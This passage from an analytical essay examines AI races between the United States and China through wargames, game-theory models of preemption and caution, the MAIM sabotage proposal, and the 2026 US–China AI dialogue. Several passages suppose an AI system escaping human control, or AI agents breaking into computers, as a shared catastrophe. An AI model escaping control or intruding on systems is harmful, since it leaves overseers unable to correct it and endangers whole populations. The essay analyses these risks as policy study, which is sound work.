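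Deterrence by retaliation requires knowing whom to retaliate against. A Cold War player who saw a nuclear explosion over Bonn had few suspects. In Robot Insurgency, an American committee that blamed China in the first turn and struck back would have attacked a country that had done nothing, and China might then have retaliated. A state secretly sabotaging a rival's AI project would benefit from the same confusion, unless the rival guessed correctly who was responsible.

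The other scenario concerns biological weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) summarises ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players debated where the thresholds for escalation and deterrence should lie, and whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes the situation completely. Players in the Cold War games already shared one clear threshold, the use of a nuclear weapon. In an AI crisis, players have to decide during the crisis itself which acts would deserve retaliation, and their opponents may decide differently.

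### Games with a team on the other side

In a few AI exercises, someone has played the rival. *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, in *TIME* magazine, gives an eyewitness account of one between an American and a Chinese team, set in 2026. Both teams believed that reaching AGI first would bring unimaginable power, and both feared what the other would do with it. The American team blocked all computer chip exports to China. The moderator then announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

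The American players had chosen an economic measure well short of an attack, but they still ended up closer to war. This fits the idea that an AI race could make a conflict over Taiwan more likely. However, the moderator raised the odds, and a moderator who believes that chip controls provoke invasions can push a game towards war, just as Bloomfield's umpires did. The Chinese team's decision about how to respond to the blockade would be more interesting evidence.

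Intelligence Rising, a game that a group of academics has been developing since 2019, has more sides, with the American and Chinese governments and the AI companies as separate teams. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a four-to-five-hour game in which players sit around a table with cards and dice and act as government leaders or company executives. The designers have found that cyberwarfare is widespread, mainly for espionage, and that cooperation is hard to achieve. They also report that the game tends to have several winners, with more than one team reaching very advanced AI.

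The frequent espionage supports Mueller's suggestion that a country that is behind may prefer to steal AI rather than destroy it. The several winners are only weak evidence against a decisive lead, because the rules of the game determine how fast each team can progress. The designers also wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and they set the game in conditions that resemble a race. Axios reports that the simulations validate fears of reckless competition. The simulations can show how a race might go wrong, but they are hardly evidence that governments will choose to race, because the game is already about a race when players sit down.

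In one AI wargame, players launched a preventive attack with conventional missiles, destroying data centres and with them much of the world's computing power. A single case doesn't show how common such decisions are, but it does undermine any claim that players regard attacks on computers as unthinkable. Although the attackers didn't cross the nuclear threshold, they crossed another that governments might take just as seriously.

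In CSIS's July 2026 exercise *Red Kraken*, members of two US House committees played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The exercise was about AI-enabled cyberattacks, not AGI, but the method could be useful for both because the same agent can play hundreds of games.

Training an agent on past hacking has a drawback for the study of restraint. The agent learns from the operations China carried out, but those its leaders considered and rejected are mostly missing from the record. It also has no city to lose. If it held back from an attack, that would reflect its training, so it would be unwise to use its restraint to predict what frightened people in Beijing would do.

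### Comparison with the Cold War games

The overall rate of nuclear use in the cyber experiment's second scenario, 9 per cent, is close to the 2 in 26 that Pauly found, but this is probably a coincidence. Half of the cyber teams had no exploit. If the researchers had given every team one and told no team it was vulnerable, the rate might have been closer to 21 per cent. The Cold War scenarios also varied, from local revolts to major wars.

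In both sets of games, most players avoided nuclear weapons even when they had some reason to think they could get away with using them. In Pauly's games, these opportunities arose mainly against enemies without nuclear weapons. The exploit-only teams faced a fully armed enemy that they could probably disable, which is much closer to what a lead in AI might offer. They also had targets worth destroying, so the explanation that fits Vietnam well, that nuclear weapons were militarily useless there, does not explain their restraint.

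The Cold War counts of nuclear use leave out attacks on nuclear forces by other means. Pauly asked why players had not used nuclear weapons, but a modern team can refuse to use them and still try to disarm its enemy with cyberattacks, commandos and conventional missiles. If AI makes such attacks more accurate, not using nuclear weapons will become a less reliable way to avoid starting a nuclear war.

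The AGI exercises are harder to compare with the older games because they are so short. Some of the older games lasted days, while players in RAND's AGI exercises have only two hours for the briefing and both turns. That may be too little time to develop the sense of responsibility that weighed on RAND's players in the 1950s. But a real warning about a rival's AI might also leave a committee only a few hours for its first discussion, and its members would probably be as new to the subject as today's players are.

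### One team cannot show mutual restraint

RAND's usual exercise has only one team, an American committee. The European versions also have one team. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played a single cabinet dealing with criminals who had misused a government-backed AI model. Using one team is a reasonable way to find out what a government would need in a crisis. It can even show one side's restraint, if the players consider an attack and decide against it.

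Mutual restraint, however, requires each side to see that the other is holding back and believe that it will continue. An American committee might decide not to sabotage China's AGI programme but move the American one to a secret underground site as a precaution. The committee may think it has been moderate, but a Chinese team might see a hidden project and conclude that time is running out. A game could reveal this only if it had two teams and each learned of the other's moves through information as imperfect as real intelligence. RAND's referees in the 1950s, who passed garbled leaks to the teams, were better equipped to study this problem than most designers of AGI exercises are today.

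RAND's designers write both turns in advance, so a player who recommends something reckless in the first turn may face no consequences for it in the second. The cyber experiment has the same limitation. Players probably fear retaliation less in a game where it never comes, so both formats may make them look bolder than they would be in a real crisis.

The briefing can bias the result toward war or peace. If it states that AGI will give its owner permanent control of the world, players who attack are only acting on that premise. Their choice does not show that real leaders would believe it, and disbelief is one of the main reasons to expect real leaders to wait. If the briefing describes AGI as just better software, nobody has a reason to go to war, so a peaceful ending is no more informative. Two Moonshots is better than either kind of scenario because it leaves the players to argue about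 what AGI would do.

A more convincing test would put two live teams against each other and vary their briefings at random. Some lagging teams would hear that they will lose their nuclear deterrent within two years, some that they might, and some that it will last. All of them would have weapons that work today. The designers would record plans for sabotage, conventional strikes and nuclear use separately, and ask the players afterwards what had stopped them. If a frightening briefing raised the share of teams that attacked from 10 to 30 per cent, researchers would need about 60 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The cyber experiment got 115 teams through two scenarios in about two years, so such a study is possible, but recruiting that many senior officials would be difficult.

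## What could restrain rivals if retaliation did not

In the cyber experiment, most teams that thought they could stop the enemy from retaliating still did not use nuclear weapons, but many tried to disarm the enemy by other means. Rival governments that no longer trusted their nuclear deterrents would need some other reason to leave each other alone. They might hold back because both sides fear an AI that escapes human control. They might also threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, or use reassurance and better protection to make an attack look pointless.

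### A disaster that both sides would share

A government can avoid retaliation by not attacking, but holding back in AI development would not protect it from an AI disaster, because a system that escaped its rival's control could ruin both countries.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out what follows from this difference by comparing a nuclear standoff with a race to deploy AGI. In the standoff, a first strike costs *I* to mount and succeeds with probability π. Success brings a prize worth *V*, failure brings a disaster that costs *D*, and doing nothing is worth zero. The strike pays only if

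*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

This is the earlier first-strike inequality with the cost of mounting the attack added. If *I* is 5, π is 0.5 and *D* is 100, the prize must be worth more than 110. If *D* rises to 200, the prize must be worth more than 210, so a worse war is less attractive to start.

In the AGI race, *I* is the cost of deploying AGI and π is the chance that it stays under control. If it does, the country that deploys first gets the whole prize, *V*, and the other gets nothing. If the AI escapes control, both suffer *D*. Going first is therefore worth π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and going second is worth −(1 − π)*D*. The term −(1 − π)*D* appears in both expressions, so it cancels when a government compares them, and going first is better whenever *V* > *I*/π. With the same numbers, the threshold is 10 whether *D* is 100, 200 or a million.

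Suppose AGI is worth 50 and *D* is 100. Going first then has an expected value of −30 and going second −50. Both countries would be better off if nobody deployed, which is worth zero, but each deploys to avoid coming second. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 10, where going first starts to beat going second, to 110, where going first becomes better than nobody deploying. If *D* rises to 200, the upper end moves to 210 but the lower end stays at 10, so a worse disaster makes more deployments irrational without preventing any of them.

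### What the cancellation depends on

Tan's algebra is sound, but the result depends on what a government expects to happen if it waits. In his model, the rival deploys instead. He describes a race already under way, in which the other side accelerates by default. If the rival would also wait, waiting is worth zero and the threshold goes back up to 110. So the prospect of a shared disaster can restrain a government only if it thinks the disaster might not happen if it waits.

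The model also assumes that both countries' systems are equally dangerous, that a disaster would hurt both equally, and that the prize goes almost entirely to the winner. Tan relaxes the first assumption. If a government thinks its own AGI has a 60 per cent chance of staying under control and its rival's only 50 per cent, going first reduces the risk for everyone. With *D* at 100, that reduction is worth 10, which is more than the cost of deploying. The government would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it, and would have even more reason to if *D* were 200. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of several AI companies.

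The same formula has a more hopeful implication, which he does not pursue. A government that thought its rival was more careful than itself would become less willing to go first as *D* rose. With the percentages reversed, its threshold would rise from 30 to 50 as *D* rose from 100 to 200. But few governments seem likely to think this about a rival.

As evidence for the model, Tan points out that the United States and China sped up their AI work in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe. A simpler explanation, that leaders did not believe the warnings, fits equally well. Under either theory, a government that thinks *D* is tiny has no reason to slow down. The two explanations call for different remedies, because better evidence of the danger would change a sceptical government's mind but not that of a government caught in Tan's race.

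Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race by itself, because it would raise both sides' estimates of *D*, and *D* cancels out. But a disaster could also change what each government expects the other to do next. A government might think for the first time that its rival was ready to pause.

### When a shared danger makes caution stable

Expectations about the rival are central to the RAND model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Two countries choose simultaneously between a cautious pace and an accelerated one. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c* to reflect the added danger. Two countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to get there first, while a cautious country facing an accelerating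 one has a smaller chance, *x*.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. One country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 60 | 44 − *c* |
| Accelerate | 76 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

A country that accelerates against a cautious rival gains 16 and loses *c*. If *c* is less than 16, both countries accelerate even though both would prefer that neither did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is more than 16, neither country wants to abandon mutual caution first. In general, mutual caution is stable when *c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

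Mutual racing is stable too, however large the danger, because *c* appears in both payoffs in the right-hand column and cancels, as *D* does in Tan's model. Tan fairly describes his model as covering a race in progress and RAND's as covering the choice before it begins. The two results are also compatible within a single game, because RAND's model gives Tan's result for a country that is certain its rival will accelerate.

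Real governments would not be certain that a rival is cautious. If *q* is the probability that it is, RAND's payoffs imply that caution is the better choice when *q* is greater than 16/*c*. A government therefore has to be about 53 per cent confident that its rival is cautious when *c* is 30, but only about 10 per cent confident when *c* is 160. Greater danger can restrain rivals by reducing how much they need to trust each other, though it does not restrain governments that do not trust each other at all.

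Abraham and colleagues also examine a race with many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Countries earn ordinary profits from AI in the meantime, and if a rival accelerates, they can punish it by accelerating too. When the prize outweighs the danger, caution becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, so an agreement that held for years could collapse near the end. Suppose *c* is 10 in the example, so that accelerating is worth a net 6 if AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent a round, caution is stable as long as it earns at least 0.67 more per round than acceleration. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn at least 6 more.

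The model assumes that both governments see the same danger. If China's leaders put *c* at 160 and American leaders put it at 10, the Americans will accelerate no matter what they expect China to do. Punishment also requires each side to know what the other is doing, so the RAND researchers stress sharing information and verifying promises. They mention nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as precedents for restraint based on shared risk. The convention is a discouraging precedent, because it had no inspections and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

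Neither model includes the option to attack. Suppose a government expects its rival to deploy a system with a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would do it 100 units of harm. Stopping the rival would reduce its expected harm by 50 units. If the disaster would be twice as harmful, the reason to attack is twice as strong. Fear of losing control of AI could therefore restrain two governments that have some trust in each other, but make two that have none more likely to use force.

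### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes to make the willingness to use force a source of stability through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that made a bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so ideally no state would try. Delaney explains that critics often confuse the paper's two claims. It predicts that states will behave this way by default, and it recommends that they make the arrangement more stable.

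Sabotage would probably begin with cyberattacks, at the bottom of Delaney's ladder of actions, which rises to missile and nuclear strikes. A country that escalated slowly could show its rival which activities it would not accept and leave time for talks. For example, China might corrupt an American training run and threaten to escalate unless the United States agreed to slow down.

The United States would have reasons to agree. American voters care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and most American goals are compatible with China remaining a great power. Delaney expects China would have to offer something in return, because Washington would be unlikely to accept sabotage from a country that was still racing. A Chinese government frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own work. But giving way might look weak, and hawks in Washington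 might prefer to fight.

Delaney puts the chance that the United States would back down at about 60 per cent if China feared disempowerment and attacked. Multiplying this by his earlier estimates of 70 and 60 per cent for those two conditions gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months. All three estimates are rough guesses. He also notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight.

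### Objections to MAIM

AI development has no clear threshold for carrying out the threat. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. NATO has never said exactly what would make it shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably fly more aggressively if it knew that NATO would never shoot.

The comparison makes restraint under MAIM look easier than it would be. A pilot who has gone too far can turn back, and everyone can see the turn on radar. A government that wanted to stop short of superintelligence would not know how early it had to stop, and its rival would struggle to confirm that it had done so.

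The leading country might also think the threat was a bluff. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, and American officials might ignore another. Small attacks would make the threat of larger ones more believable, but they would not solve a problem that RAND's Michael Mazarr raises in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*: a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could use it to prevent the strike.

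MAIM would then fail for the same reason nuclear deterrence would. An AI that could find submarines and intercept missiles could probably also catch saboteurs and repair a corrupted model. The threat of sabotage therefore has to deter rivals before anyone has such a system, when the evidence of danger is still weak.

If the leading country could replace its destroyed chips within about a year, as in the earlier example, its rival would have to keep attacking until the two governments made a deal. Delaney warns that even after a deal, each would feel pressure to restart in secret unless it could check that the other had not. MAIM therefore needs much the same verification as an ordinary agreement to slow down. Its supporters can fairly reply that the threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to negotiate such an agreement.

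Mazarr's greatest worry is escalation. In an earlier essay, he and two RAND colleagues predicted that each side would watch the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A training run can fail because of a software bug, and a government that expected sabotage might mistake every failure for an attack.

### Whether MAIM deters preventive attack or licenses it

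MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Cold War deterrence rested on forces that neither side had to use unless the other attacked. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first to enforce the rule against seeking dominance.

Thomas Schelling distinguished between deterrence, which discourages an opponent from starting something, and compellence, which makes the opponent stop or reverse something. Compellence is usually harder because the opponent has to give way visibly. Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as deterrence. But American and Chinese companies are already building more powerful AI, so a government that wanted them to stop would often have to compel them.

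MAIM would therefore permit preventive attacks to deter a race for dominance. Sabotaging an AI project that might become dangerous in a few years is a preventive attack even if nobody is hurt. The best defence of the proposal is that a lagging country with a reliable and fairly safe way to delay its rival would have little reason to fire missiles. If both governments came to regard sabotage as an unpleasant but normal part of competition, as they already regard spying, the victim might not escalate.

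That would require both governments to follow the same rules. Delaney lists promising severe retaliation for any sabotage as an option for Americans who would rather win the race than accept MAIM. If the United States had promised to answer a cyberattack on a data centre with force, but China believed it would tolerate one, a minor operation could start a war that neither wanted. The cyber experiment produced a similar mismatch over attacks on nuclear command systems.

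MAIM would also require countries to remain vulnerable on purpose. Delaney suggests that its supporters should want data centres to be in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and AI companies to stop short of the highest level of security, so that rivals could see what they were building and cyberattacks would work. The superpowers reasoned similarly when they limited missile defences in 1972. But weak security at an AI company also helps thieves copy its models, a risk that limiting missile defences did not create for missiles. This would undermine another part of Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy, which is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

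The vulnerability might not be mutual either, because a country with few important data centres has little to fear from attacks on them. Delaney thinks Russia could have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has little hope of competing.

Philip Root's RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest game, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other, no matter what the other does, so both choose sabotage.

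This is a serious problem for MAIM, because a threat deters a country only if the country is safer when it holds back. If China would gain from sabotaging American AI even when the United States was being careful, being careful would not protect the United States. For MAIM to work, sabotage must be safe enough for the threat to be believable, yet risky enough that no government would do it without cause. A covert cyberattack may carry too little risk to discourage unprovoked use, and a missile strike may be too dangerous to be a believable threat.

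Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse. Abraham and colleagues find instead that repeated play can help countries cooperate if they care enough about the future. These results depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses, and nobody knows which payoffs resemble those of real leaders. In Root's last model, dangers such as misuse and loss of control accumulate over time, which could give the two countries a reason to cooperate to stop the technology from spreading. The RAND prisoner's-dilemma model also treats shared danger as a reason for restraint.

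### Making an attack look pointless

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to prevent an attack on a country's AI projects. The country can protect the projects so that an attack looks likely to fail. It can threaten to retaliate. Or it can offer its rival something, such as transparency or shared technology, that makes peace more attractive than attacking.

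Threats of retaliation work best against attacks that are easy to trace. Everyone would know who had launched a missile strike, but an attacker might hope to hide its part in a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination. Threats are therefore weaker against these attacks, which are also the ones a lagging country would be most likely to try.

The invented example of a laggard deciding whether to attack illustrates what protection and reassurance could achieve. The table shows the minimum probability the laggard's leaders would have to assign to domination before they chose an attack with a 20 per cent risk of nuclear war, or sabotage with a 5 per cent risk.

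| Change | Dangerous attack | Low-risk sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Better protection (chance of stopping the programme falls from 0.5 to 0.2) | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Reassurance (loss from domination falls from 60 to 40) | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Both | No belief is enough | 0.52 |

Protection and reassurance together rule out the dangerous attack, but sabotage remains attractive to leaders who think domination is slightly more likely than not. A policy combining the two could prevent a war without ending covert attacks, and it would have to keep those attacks from escalating.

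Mazarr combines the two in a proposal he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and back the promise with transparency and cooperation against common threats such as AI-designed biological weapons. A country that gained new AI-based powers would use them with restraint, so that others did not think it meant to subjugate them. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make its AI industry and wider society more resilient by dispersing and hardening data centres, greatly improving cybersecurity, and practising how to run essential services after a disruption.

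The proposal relies on Mazarr's view that superintelligence will arrive through thousands of small steps, faster in some fields than in others, and that many discoveries will take years to test and manufacture. If he is right, no government will face a moment when it must attack or submit, and modest promises may be enough to keep the peace. But if one country pulls far ahead in a few months, a promise not to attack will mean little to a government that expects to lose its independence. He thinks his approach includes enough "shock absorbers" for that case too, but the promise would be the first part to fail.

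Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy depends less on how fast AI develops. It also relies on resilience, but its aim is to avoid disaster and keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. In nuclear planning, forces "ride out" an attack when they absorb it before retaliating. A government that could ride out a rival's AI breakthrough would not have to decide in a hurry whether to strike.

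MAIM works better if data centres are exposed, while Resilient Equilibrium works better if they are hidden and hardened. Hiding them may alarm the rival, though. Mazarr also calls for transparency, but a country cannot both conceal its data centres and open them to inspection. It would have to choose what to reveal, perhaps a project's purpose and size but not its location.

Protecting society is less of a problem, because defending hospitals and power stations better threatens nobody. It also reduces what a country would lose if its rival pulled ahead.

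Vaynman and Volpe, two other contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that ordinary arms control could give rivals the trust they lack. Nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities that inspectors can recognise, but civilian and military AI are often the same software on the same chips, so inspectors would need deep access to a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree on ways to mark military AI, such as special hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to keep access to government contracts and rich markets.

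Clear labels could reduce fears about particular weapons. They would do less to reduce fears about superintelligence, because a system capable enough to transform the civilian economy could probably also design weapons, and rivals would worry about that ability however the system was labeled.

### Sharing the benefits

A country has less to fear from coming second if second place is worth more. In the RAND example, raising the second country's payoff from 20 to 60 halves the gain from accelerating against a cautious rival, from 16 to 8. A smaller shared danger is then enough to make caution stable.

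Tan calculates how much of the prize the winner would have to share to eliminate his suicide region. With a deployment cost of 5, an even chance of control and a loss of 100 from disaster, the loser of the race would have to receive about 48 per cent. An equal split would remove the incentive to go first, since the winner would bear the full cost of deployment for the same reward as the loser. These figures assume that nothing else restrains a government, but they suggest that token sharing, such as access to a few medical discoveries, would not change the race much.

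The larger difficulty is the commitment problem. A country with a decisive advantage could keep everything, and its rival knows this before the race ends. A promise to share would be more believable if sharing started early, while both countries could still punish a breach. They could exchange technology as they developed it or jointly own important facilities. But each would be strengthening a competitor, and American chip policy is currently moving away from sharing.

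Tan's other remedy is to require whoever deploys first to put down a large deposit in advance and forfeit it if the AI lacks an independent safety certificate. To match the harm to both countries, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to either one. He accepts that nobody could put up that much for a disaster that ruined the world. A smaller deposit could still make a company more careful, but no authority exists that could hold deposits from two superpowers.

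He expects better monitoring to have mixed effects. If each side can see that the other is years from AGI, both can take their time. If one sees that the other is weeks away, it may rush out an unsafe system. Monitoring would therefore need to come with sharing, so that a country that saw it was about to lose could accept the result.

### Keeping retaliation alive

The most direct answer to a failing deterrent is to repair it. A country could adopt many of the countermeasures on Fearon's list, such as decoys and new hiding places, without matching its rival's AI. A country that trusts its deterrent does not have to believe its rival's promises or find the rival's secret data centres, because it can still prevent an invasion if it loses the AI race.

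Protecting nuclear forces may also be easier to agree on than limiting AI. The joint American and Soviet statement of 1990 on survivable systems is a precedent. The same reasoning would favour new submarines and better-protected communications over dead-hand systems or wider authority to launch, which preserve the ability to retaliate but make accidents more likely. The two rivals could also agree not to break into each other's nuclear command networks, though neither could easily check that the other was complying.

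Such measures would probably do more to restrain rivals from attacking AI projects than promises or threats of sabotage, because they reduce the fear that would motivate an attack. But if AI advances as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, new defences may become outdated before they are finished. A state with a secure deterrent could also still suffer political subversion or fall far behind economically, so its leaders might fear losing power even if no foreign army could invade.

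### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, though mainly about accidents and misuse. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to begin a government dialogue on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China's Commerce Ministry said that officials held a first discussion during trade talks in September, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

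The White House calls these talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily limited to systems far more capable than people. The announcement included plans for another exchange by November. It gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

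Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the United States, has suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both governments could want to prevent these dangers without giving up the race.

Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describe how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects a warning when an AI agent breaks into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

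Bessent said in a speech that the United States had established the dialogue and that the two countries were setting up the channel, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, there would be more cooperation on AI. By 20 November, however, neither government appeared to have announced that the November round had taken place or that the channel was working.

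Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is the most specific result so far. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent added that the new agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. Four days before he spoke, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries.

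Human control would reduce the risk that a machine starts a war by mistake, but it would not stop a preventive attack, which a president or general secretary would order deliberately. None of the terms announced so far limits AI development, protects data centres from sabotage or lets either country inspect the other's projects. In RAND's model, the talks may help the two governments agree on how large the danger is, but they give neither much evidence that the other will be cautious.

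The channel could be more useful in a crisis like the one in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, where players had to decide whom to blame for an untraceable cyberattack. A quick Chinese denial backed by technical evidence might stop an American committee from retaliating against the wrong country. But the denial would help only if the Americans believed it, and a government that was secretly sabotaging its rival's AI would have to lie over the same channel.
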